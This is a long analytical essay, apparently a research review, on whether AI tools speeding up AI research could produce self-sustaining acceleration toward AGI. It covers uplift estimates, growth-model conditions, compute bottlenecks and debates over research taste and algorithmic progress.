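Kwa also uses the eightfold rise in code output to put a lower limit on σ. If research needed code and other work in strictly fixed proportions, code output could not have more than doubled. A σ below 0.5 would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and took up less than 17 per cent of people's time, which he finds hard to believe. But this inference assumes that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. Someone convinced that code cannot replace judgement could instead conclude that much of the new code was not worth writing.

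### What the extra code is worth

In an analysis of coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) gives two reasons why time saved on tasks exceeds the gain in productivity. Transcripts leave out work that people do without AI, and people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to be less valuable. In a simple example from Kwa, a team still spends half its time coding but codes 8 times faster. The speed-up on coding tasks alone is 8. Everything the team now produces, including its non-coding work, would have taken 4.5 times as long by hand. But the team would never have chosen to write so much code by hand, and the value of its output rises by a factor of 2.83. If the team had kept its old mix of work, the factor would be 1.78. A claim about uplift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures it uses.

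Estimates of the time AI saves can greatly overstate how much extra work a company gains. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but no manager would have assigned an engineer to that job for four years, so Anthropic did not gain four years of work it would otherwise have paid for. Epoch AI likewise treats its own estimates of time saved on contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

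Kwa's note discusses three reasons why eight times as much code could be worth less than it seems. The simplest is verbosity. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval). Researchers may also now write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Finally, people may write code because writing it with AI is fun.

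He tries to account for some of this. If AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. But his simple estimate of 2.83 assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. A 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise it to 3.22. He settles on about 2.5.

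Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single metric. Rush argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it should be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code per person is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa partly answers the point about verbosity by noting that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, even though AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. This does not address the concern that much of the newer code is of little use.

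The disagreement is narrower than it looks because the simple model estimates uplift as the square root of the increase in code output, which shrinks any error in the line count. Uplift is below 2 in this model only if real output has risen less than fourfold, which would mean the line count overstates the increase by more than a factor of two. Rush's guesses imply that it overstates the increase by a factor of about three. METR's interval for verbosity alone extends past two, but it comes from ten developers using tools that are now old. It is therefore uncertain on this evidence whether uplift passed 2 by mid-2026, but even Rush's numbers imply a substantial speed-up.

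### From faster researchers to faster progress

Kwa estimates what he calls serial uplift. A serial uplift of 2 is worth as much as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. That is more valuable than a parallel uplift of 2, which is equivalent to having twice as many researchers, because a larger staff duplicates effort and some steps have to wait for others.

Neither kind translates directly into faster AI progress, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research rises as

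(labour speed-up)<sup>0.55</sup> × (growth in compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa therefore considers his estimate compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that its overall speed-up was still well below twofold.

How much sooner AI tools would bring AGI depends partly on how much of AI progress they speed up. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI is eight years away at today's pace. If new tools immediately double the pace of all progress and have no further effect, AGI arrives in four years. But perhaps only half of today's progress comes from software, and the rest comes from additional compute, which arrives no faster than before. If the tools double only the software half, each calendar year brings 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 years' worth of progress at today's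 pace, and AGI arrives in about 5.3 years.

Better AI should also give more help over time. Let the software multiplier start at 1.3 and double every two years. The wait T then satisfies

0.5T + 0.5 × 1.3 × (2/ln 2) × (2<sup>T/2</sup> − 1) = 8

where the first term is progress from compute and the second is progress from software. The solution is about 4.1 years. If the same rising multiplier applied to all progress, the wait would be 3.3 years.

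| What AI speeds up | Multiplier | Wait for AGI | Overall pace at arrival, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress | 2 throughout | 4.0 years | 2.0 times |
| Software only | 2 throughout | 5.3 years | 1.5 times |
| Software only | 1.3, doubling every two years | 4.1 years | 3.2 times |
| All progress | 1.3, doubling every two years | 3.3 years | 4.1 times |

Doubling the rate of all progress and applying a rising multiplier to software progress alone lead to AGI at almost the same date, but with the rising multiplier, progress is considerably faster when AGI arrives. In the early years, a rising software multiplier is hard to distinguish from a constant one. After two years, the rising multiplier has produced 2.9 years' worth of progress and the constant one 3.0.

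The two software-only cases assume that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of compute. If AGI needs hardware that will not exist for eight years, however good the algorithms are, the wait remains eight years. Better algorithms could also reduce the amount of hardware that AGI needs, but only up to a point.

None of these waits depends on self-sustaining acceleration. The multiplier could be rising because companies keep buying chips and running larger models on them, even if the rise looks self-sustaining. In one of Kwa's illustrations, compute grows eightfold in two years, researcher uplift reaches about 3.5, and research then runs 5.1 times faster. Compute growth contributes a factor of 2.5 and AI labour a factor of 2. Much of the acceleration could therefore stop if companies stopped buying chips. In a short note on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) also discusses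 several ways an acceleration could fade, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

AI feedback that is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration can still bring AGI much earlier. In the earlier example, a fixed staff needs a year for its first doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the last. If compute is fixed too, ten doublings take 1,023 years. Suppose AI then helps, so that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes research about 0.5 per cent faster. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that is half the strength that self-sustaining acceleration would require here. Each doubling still takes longer than the one before, from ten months for the first to almost nineteen years for the tenth, but all ten take only 62 years. If AGI came at the end of them, the feedback would have brought it forward by more than nine centuries.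 If the feedback grew no stronger after that, the next doubling would take another 26 years.

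## Can AI research be automated before other work, and would the gains carry over?

For self-improvement to be the route to AGI, AI has to become good at AI research while people still outperform it at much other work, and the faster research then has to improve its other abilities. Either step could fail. If AI research is among the last jobs that AI masters, few other abilities will be left for self-improvement to speed up. If the gains stay within AI research, the result is a system that is very good at optimising neural networks but still cannot do a biologist's job.

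### Why AI research might come early

Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work, partly for technical reasons. The work is mostly digital and often has a clear measure of success, such as whether a change to a training procedure lets a model reach the same accuracy with less compute. An agent can make the change, see the result and try again, and its developer can train it on thousands of such attempts.

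They also argue that an AI developer has a strong reason to automate its own research first, because doing so gives it a large advantage over its rivals. It has better data than anyone else on how AI researchers work, and it employs the experts who can judge the results. To automate hospital administration, by contrast, it would first have to find out how hospitals run.

Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and lets a model practise on problems with checkable answers. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By Patel's account, a model has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. If AI research is similar, models could improve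 at it just as quickly while lagging at work that is harder to check.

The comparison is imperfect because testing a training method takes much more compute than checking a proof. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, whereas a correct proof stays correct.

A task can also be hard for AI even when success is easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues summarise recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had between 8 and 40 hours, but they often failed at complex debugging. It is usually easy to check whether a bug is gone, but hard to find its cause among many interacting parts. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

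Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This extrapolation helps estimate when AI might automate such projects, but it provides little evidence about whether other work would be automated later.

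AI research does not have to be automated first. Programming, mathematics and the search for security flaws are just as digital and often as easy to check. In 2022, Christiano guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Most of that range is therefore compatible with Chan and colleagues' view. Even at 60 per cent, faster AI research could help automate the remaining 40 per cent of tasks.

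### Does research judgement require general intelligence?

The main argument against automating AI research early is that it requires research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The head of a research team must decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a fault in the code, whether a struggling project deserves another month, and what users will want from a model that does not exist yet. None of these decisions can be tested quickly. People learn to make them through years of varied experience, and a system that could learn to make them could presumably learn a lawyer's or a manager's judgement too. On this view, an AI that could do all of AI research would already be an AGI, so AI research cannot be fully automated before AGI.

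We can't tell from human researchers whether AI research requires general intelligence, because every good researcher so far has had it. Strong human Go players also have general intelligence, and they rely on a sense of which moves are promising. AlphaGo Zero acquired such a sense without being able to do anything except play Go.

Parts of research taste may be narrow in the same way. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers on research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

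These are mostly small decisions, such as what to try next in an existing project. A system would have far fewer examples of larger decisions to learn from. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of finished games, but an AI company completes few full-scale training runs, and it may take years to find out whether a new research direction works. The company can, however, run thousands of small experiments and train a model to predict their results. A narrow system might therefore learn to choose small experiments well long before it could choose a company's research direction.

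Direct tests of AI's research ability have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who found that AI-generated research ideas rate highly compared with human ones, and Trehan and Chopra, who found weaknesses in taste and execution. The ratings are weak evidence of taste because they measure how promising an idea sounds, and many promising ideas fail when tested.

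### What partial automation can achieve

Even if full automation requires AGI, AI can speed up the research that leads to it. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists taste, creativity and bureaucracy as examples of what might remain when AI does 95 per cent of a process. If the other 5 per cent is a share of working time and stays at human speed, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20 times. If judgement takes 20 per cent of the time, the limit is five times. Shortages of compute may keep the speed-up well below either limit, but even a fivefold speed-up would shorten the last five years before AGI to one.

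AI may also need less research taste than people do. Technologik compares this to the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which got around the bottlenecks of Western research by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. An automated research group could similarly test many ideas that a good human researcher would reject at once, and find the few that work. This would use more compute. Technologik adds that the Indian industry needed years of trial and adaptation before its approach worked.

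Anthropic's experience is some evidence that AI can help a great deal without full research judgement. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. If the estimate is right, AI produced most of a roughly twofold speed-up while, by Anthropic's account, still depending on people for the most important work.

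If taste requires general intelligence, human judgement would limit the speed-up until AGI arrived, so more of the acceleration would come after AGI than before it. The limit would then disappear, because the new systems could supply judgement as easily as they write code. If taste is a narrow skill, the limit would disappear earlier, and more of the acceleration would help to bring AGI about.

Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expected this to happen first below the frontier, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the work of many people. Full automation on a small model would not settle whether frontier research can be automated, because people have already discovered good training methods for small models. A system could follow and refine those methods without having to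 judge which untested ideas deserve a full-scale run.

### Faster research without broader ability

Cunningham and colleagues consider what could happen if AI made AI research much faster. They divide a model's capability into two parts: narrow capability (C₁), its ability to improve AI algorithms, and broad capability (C₂), its ability to do economically valuable work in general. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. AI research can therefore keep accelerating while broad capability hardly changes.

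If a company's automated researchers kept doubling the efficiency of its training algorithms, a model that writes low-level code for chips could use each improvement at once, because it can write a program, time it and try again thousands of times a day. A model that controls a kitchen robot has to learn from robots handling pans, and frying an egg would take just as long as before. A better algorithm can learn more from the existing recordings, but after several doublings there is less left to learn. In biology, too, if a model proposes that blocking a certain protein will slow the growth of tumour cells, researchers have to wait for the cells to grow to find out whether the proposal is right.

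Whether broad capability accelerates depends on how quickly these benefits shrink. The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the pass-through. If each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 15 per cent faster but cuts the pass-through by 20 per cent, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 8 per cent per doubling, even though the underlying research is speeding up.

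Cunningham and colleagues express this by adding a term to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Broad capability accelerates only if

ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,C₁</sub> ε<sub>C₁,A</sub> + d log ε<sub>C₂,A</sub> / d log A > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The terms before the final plus sign measure how strongly better algorithms speed up the discovery of further ones, directly and through narrow capability. Efficiency accelerates if those terms alone sum to more than 1. The final term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If it is negative, the earlier terms must be correspondingly larger.

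The table below shows how much this term can matter. In every row, the feedback terms add up to 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, so ten doublings take just under six years. Efficiency is then growing four times as fast as at the start. The first doubling adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures broad capability by combining scores on many benchmarks. That is about what Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies. The other figures are invented.

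| Change in pass-through with each doubling of efficiency | Left-hand side of the condition | Pace of broad progress after ten doublings, compared with the start | Broad capability gained by then | Most it could ever gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 4.0 times | 45 points | No limit |
| Falls by 10% | 1.05 | 1.4 times | 29 points | 45 points |
| Falls by 20% | 0.88 | 0.43 times | 20 points | 22.5 points |

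When the pass-through falls by 10 per cent, broad capability keeps accelerating but never gains more than 45 points, because each doubling comes faster but adds less than the last. The condition therefore does not determine whether AGI arrives, which depends on how far broad capability rises rather than how fast. If 20 points were enough, the route would succeed even in the bottom row, where broad progress slows, but if 50 were needed, it would fail even in the middle row, where broad progress accelerates. Nobody knows how many points are needed. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

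### How well do the gains carry over?

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, which would mean that gains carry over without shrinking. They base this on the Epoch index, which has risen by roughly the same number of points each time training compute has grown by a given factor, across many orders of magnitude. They also assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. They note that research by Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on this assumption, because algorithmic progress appears to have been faster for large models than for small ones.

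This index is also a flawed measure of broad capability, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks whose answers are quick to check, and those are the tasks where narrow progress should show up. The index could keep rising on its old trend while the kitchen robot fell further behind. The past trend also comes from years when people chose the research directions and the supply of training data was growing. Automated researchers that pursue whatever they can measure may find improvements that carry over less well. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow capabilities more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

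The way developers train their models is another reason for doubt. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026) reproduces an essay in which Patel observed that companies were training skills into their models using tasks with checkable outcomes. Patel argued that this made little sense if the models were close to learning as people do. Someone who can learn on the job does not need a separate course for every piece of office software. But companies might train skills one by one because it gives them a useful product sooner, even if they expect a better learner in a few years.

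By November 2026 Patel was predicting that automated engineers would build tens of thousands of times more of these training environments than exist now. That many environments could broaden AI's abilities even if skills carried over to one another no better than before. But this would work only for tasks that developers can turn into environments. In an interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel discussed why many real-world tasks can't be turned into them. Human writing is a limited substitute. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress past 2028.

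Slow experiments limit what AI can do after AGI more than they delay AGI itself. Human biologists become experts after a few years of slow experiments, so a system that learned as efficiently could match them with a similar amount of data. It would still have to wait for cells to grow before making new discoveries. Current models need far more examples than people do because of flaws in their algorithms, which AI research could fix. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system pursuing higher benchmark scores might discover highly efficient learning algorithms that keep updating a model while it is in use. Narrow progress could then quickly lead to broad progress.

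### Are language models the wrong starting point?

Some critics believe that present methods will not lead to general intelligence however efficient they become. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now heads AMI Labs, called large language models very limited and "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence in a Paris lecture in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He proposes instead a design called JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings. Such systems, known as world models, would learn how the physical world works and predict how it will change.

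Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports one of LeCun's reasons, a comparison of the data that language models and children receive. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which is about 60 terabytes at 3 bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 100 terabytes of visual data, at about 2 megabytes per second. The child has therefore received at least as much data as the model, and that data carries far more information about physical space and cause and effect.

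The comparison shows that text is a small part of what a person could learn from. It does not show that general intelligence requires so much visual data, since people born blind develop it without any, although they still learn through touch and movement. It also does not rule out training current kinds of neural networks on video.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. In an interview published in November 2026, he said companies had been wrapping their models in conventional software since late 2023. "Everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it," he said (translated from Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA*, 2026).

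Infobae's example is Claude Code, whose source code of more than 500,000 lines Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop: the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But a line count does not show where a system's ability comes from. In Claude Code, the model supplies the knowledge, and the software around it manages permissions, tools and memory. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge in their rules.

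If Marcus is right about hybrids, that may even strengthen the case for self-improvement, because the missing part would be conventional software, which AI is already good at writing. LeCun's criticism is harder to answer because it calls for a different way of learning.

### Could automated researchers find better methods?

Even if LeCun is right that a language model can never become an AGI, language models could still help people build one, just as human researchers invented neural networks without resembling them. A language model that was very good at AI research could work on world models, and the system that reached AGI might have no language model inside it. Technologik raises this possibility and expects some version of it in the coming decade, at first through researchers working with AI agents on problems that neither could solve alone. But it doubts that current systems, which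 are strong at exploiting existing approaches, will be as good at creating new ones.

So far, the evidence mostly shows AI improving existing methods. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites several observers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who say that AI now contributes to frontier research on its own but makes only the easiest advances. In January 2026, an AI method called TTT-Discover improved a piece of chip code used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, by more than 15 per cent over the best human versions. Expert engineers judged that it had used much the same strategy as the best humans but executed it better. By contrast, people devised Muon, a new optimisation method that in 2024 cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 per cent, though even Muon improved the training of neural networks rather than providing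 an alternative to them.

New approaches are also harder to recognise than improvements to old ones. Patel and Sanderson discuss how the value of a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics can take a century to become clear. Deep learning did not work well in 2003, and an automated laboratory that kept only that year's best-scoring methods would have discarded it. Automated researchers could partly make up for this by retesting abandoned ideas on modern chips, far more cheaply than people can. To show that they can escape the limits of present methods, they would need to find an approach that people were not already pursuing and that works where data are scarce, for instance one that lets a robot learn a new task from a handful of attempts.

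## When would the speed-up sustain itself, and what could stop it?

Acceleration sustains itself when each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Jones's growth equation makes this comparison exact. Let R stand for total research effort, which now includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at the rate

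Ȧ = δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

where λ again reflects duplicated effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### The condition

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ/A = δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

Now suppose that whenever A rises by 1 per cent, better AI raises research effort by s per cent. R is then proportional to A<sup>s</sup>, and the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λs−β</sup>. Growth speeds up as A rises only if λs is greater than β. Economists call λ/β the returns to research, or r, so the condition is

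r × s > 1

In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort raises efficiency by r per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds s per cent to research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by another r × s per cent. If r × s is greater than 1, each gain is bigger than the one that caused it, and progress keeps speeding up even with people and compute fixed. The product r × s is similar to Christiano's k, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

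In the simplest case, s is below 1 while people still do part of the work. If AI labour has a weight of 0.3 in research effort, doubling that labour multiplies effort by 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.23, and s is 0.3. At full automation s is 1, because an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues also consider gains in training efficiency, which produce better AI researchers rather than more of them. They assume s is 1 there too, but say this may be questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, s could be above 1.

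If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5. At an s of 0.3, the product of r and s is 0.45 and the speed-up fades. The threshold is an s of about 0.67, where the product reaches 1. In every row of the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| s | r × s | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.21 times | 27 years |
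| 0.67 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.84 times | 5.2 years |

With these figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining well before full automation, so it could help bring about AGI. With an r of 0.9, even full automation would not sustain the acceleration. If a company replaced its researchers with a far larger automated workforce, its progress would speed up once and then gradually slow. Published estimates of r for AI research tend to be above 1 but are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence from software research inconclusive.

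### What must one more index point be worth?

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of r. If efficiency grows at a steady pace, R<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup> must be constant, which means that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples each year. Staff at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have each also grown about threefold a year, so their estimate of r is 1.

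They split s into two steps and measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index compares models tested on different benchmarks by using a statistical method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Across models, a 1 per cent rise in training compute is associated with a gain of about 0.065 points on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds the same amount. With r at 1, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

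The choice of index hardly affects the result. If Epoch AI stretched the scale so that every gap between models doubled, the same rise in compute would yield twice as many points, and each point would need to add only half as much productivity.

They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold rise in productivity. A fourfold rise over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to 9 per cent a point, which makes r × s about 0.56. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

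The fourfold uplift is the weakest number in this calculation. It comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster people work, whereas the condition concerns all research effort, including experiments. Kwa borrowed a rough rule from Greenblatt, in which research pace rises with labour to the power 0.55. Under that rule, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold. Each point then adds about 5 per cent, and r × s is about 0.31.

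An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.3 over the first eight points and from 1.3 to 4 over the next eight, the average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the later points would be worth 15 per cent each, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

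The threshold changes with r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly efficiency growth ranging from 2.5-fold for the main training stage of the largest models to tenfold for the whole training process.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Rise in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
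| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would be 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But the tenfold figure fits badly with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. Growth at that rate, combined with tenfold gains in efficiency, should raise the index by about 25 points a year, not 14. Either training compute has almost stopped growing, or a given gain in efficiency is worth fewer points than the calibration assumes. In the second case, the threshold returns to about 13 per cent.

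Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate s from a company's budget. If a company divides its research budget to get the most research effort, each input's share of that budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. They infer from older data that one more index point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. With r at 1, a company at the upper end of that range would pass the threshold only if running AI researchers took up more than half of its research budget. A company at the lower end would fall just short even if running them took up the entire budget.

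No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 per cent. If each point were worth 9 per cent, AI researchers would have to take up about 30 to 60 per cent of the research budget, but Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is still low. This is another reason to suspect that the fourfold uplift is too high, although the older data may understate what a more capable model contributes.

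In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose and a first draft. METR's *Notes*, a list of the organisation's informal research updates, included no revised calibration as of 16 November 2026. METR later found that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, but this doesn't provide the calibration because it measures the company's speed, while the condition depends on how much each further gain in capability would increase that speed.

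### Would researchers run out of experiments?

AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine how this would affect a company that has fully automated its research but has a fixed stock of chips. The effect depends on σ, their measure of how easily thinking can replace experiments.

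| Ease of substitution (σ) | s as AI labour keeps growing | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | approaches 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | equals labour's weight in research | r × that weight above 1 |
| Below 1 | approaches 0 | ideas must get easier to find |

If labour and experiments start with equal weight and σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour could at most double it. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule, r must exceed 1.8 for the speed-up to sustain itself, even at full automation. In both cases, r describes the returns to labour and compute together. An r that economists estimate from labour alone is lower because it already includes the slowing effect of scarce compute.

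Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute nevertheless took up a growing share of companies' spending, then it was a good substitute for labour. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58. By that estimate, a shortage of compute need not prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

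But this assumes that a unit of compute stays equally useful however large the best models become. Small experiments can mislead, so researchers may need larger ones as the best models grow. The number of useful experiments would then depend on research compute divided by the compute in a full training run. Training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of proportional size became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they had no good substitute for it. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of experiments, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

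In this version, more efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but raise the effective scale of the full training run in the same proportion.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute in every company and every year. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would not affect the results if the true fraction were constant, but could distort both if it varied. The assumption is a particular problem for the version with growing experiments, because it holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant throughout the data. The higher estimate of σ also fell from 2.58 to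 0.89, just below the value at which compute would become a bottleneck, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way.

Taken literally, a σ of 0 is hard to reconcile with steady past progress. If the number of frontier-scale experiments stayed constant and extra researchers added nothing, research effort would not have grown since 2014, and progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Researchers must have found ways to learn more from the experiments they had, unless growth in computing power produced much of the measured progress in algorithms.

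Chan and colleagues similarly reply that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might find better ways to do so. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that could learn as much from experiments at a thousandth of full scale could run a thousand times as many. But that gain would come only once. To keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, or find improvements that need no experiments.

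### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Growth in computing power may account for much of the apparent progress in algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and swapped out modern components to see how much more compute a model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Those improvements and the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

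Most of the missing progress came from two changes whose value depended on scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In training runs at several model sizes, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. The second change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and these two changes made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

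This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, very few for a modern language model. But if they are right, historical data make r look higher than it would be on fixed chips, as Chan and colleagues accept. The gains of the past decade came while developers were rapidly adding compute, and the same inventions would have achieved much less without it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

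C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in algorithms adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also offer a reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever more compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as many university laboratories do. An automated workforce could do the same, and the historical pattern would then be a poor guide to what it could find.

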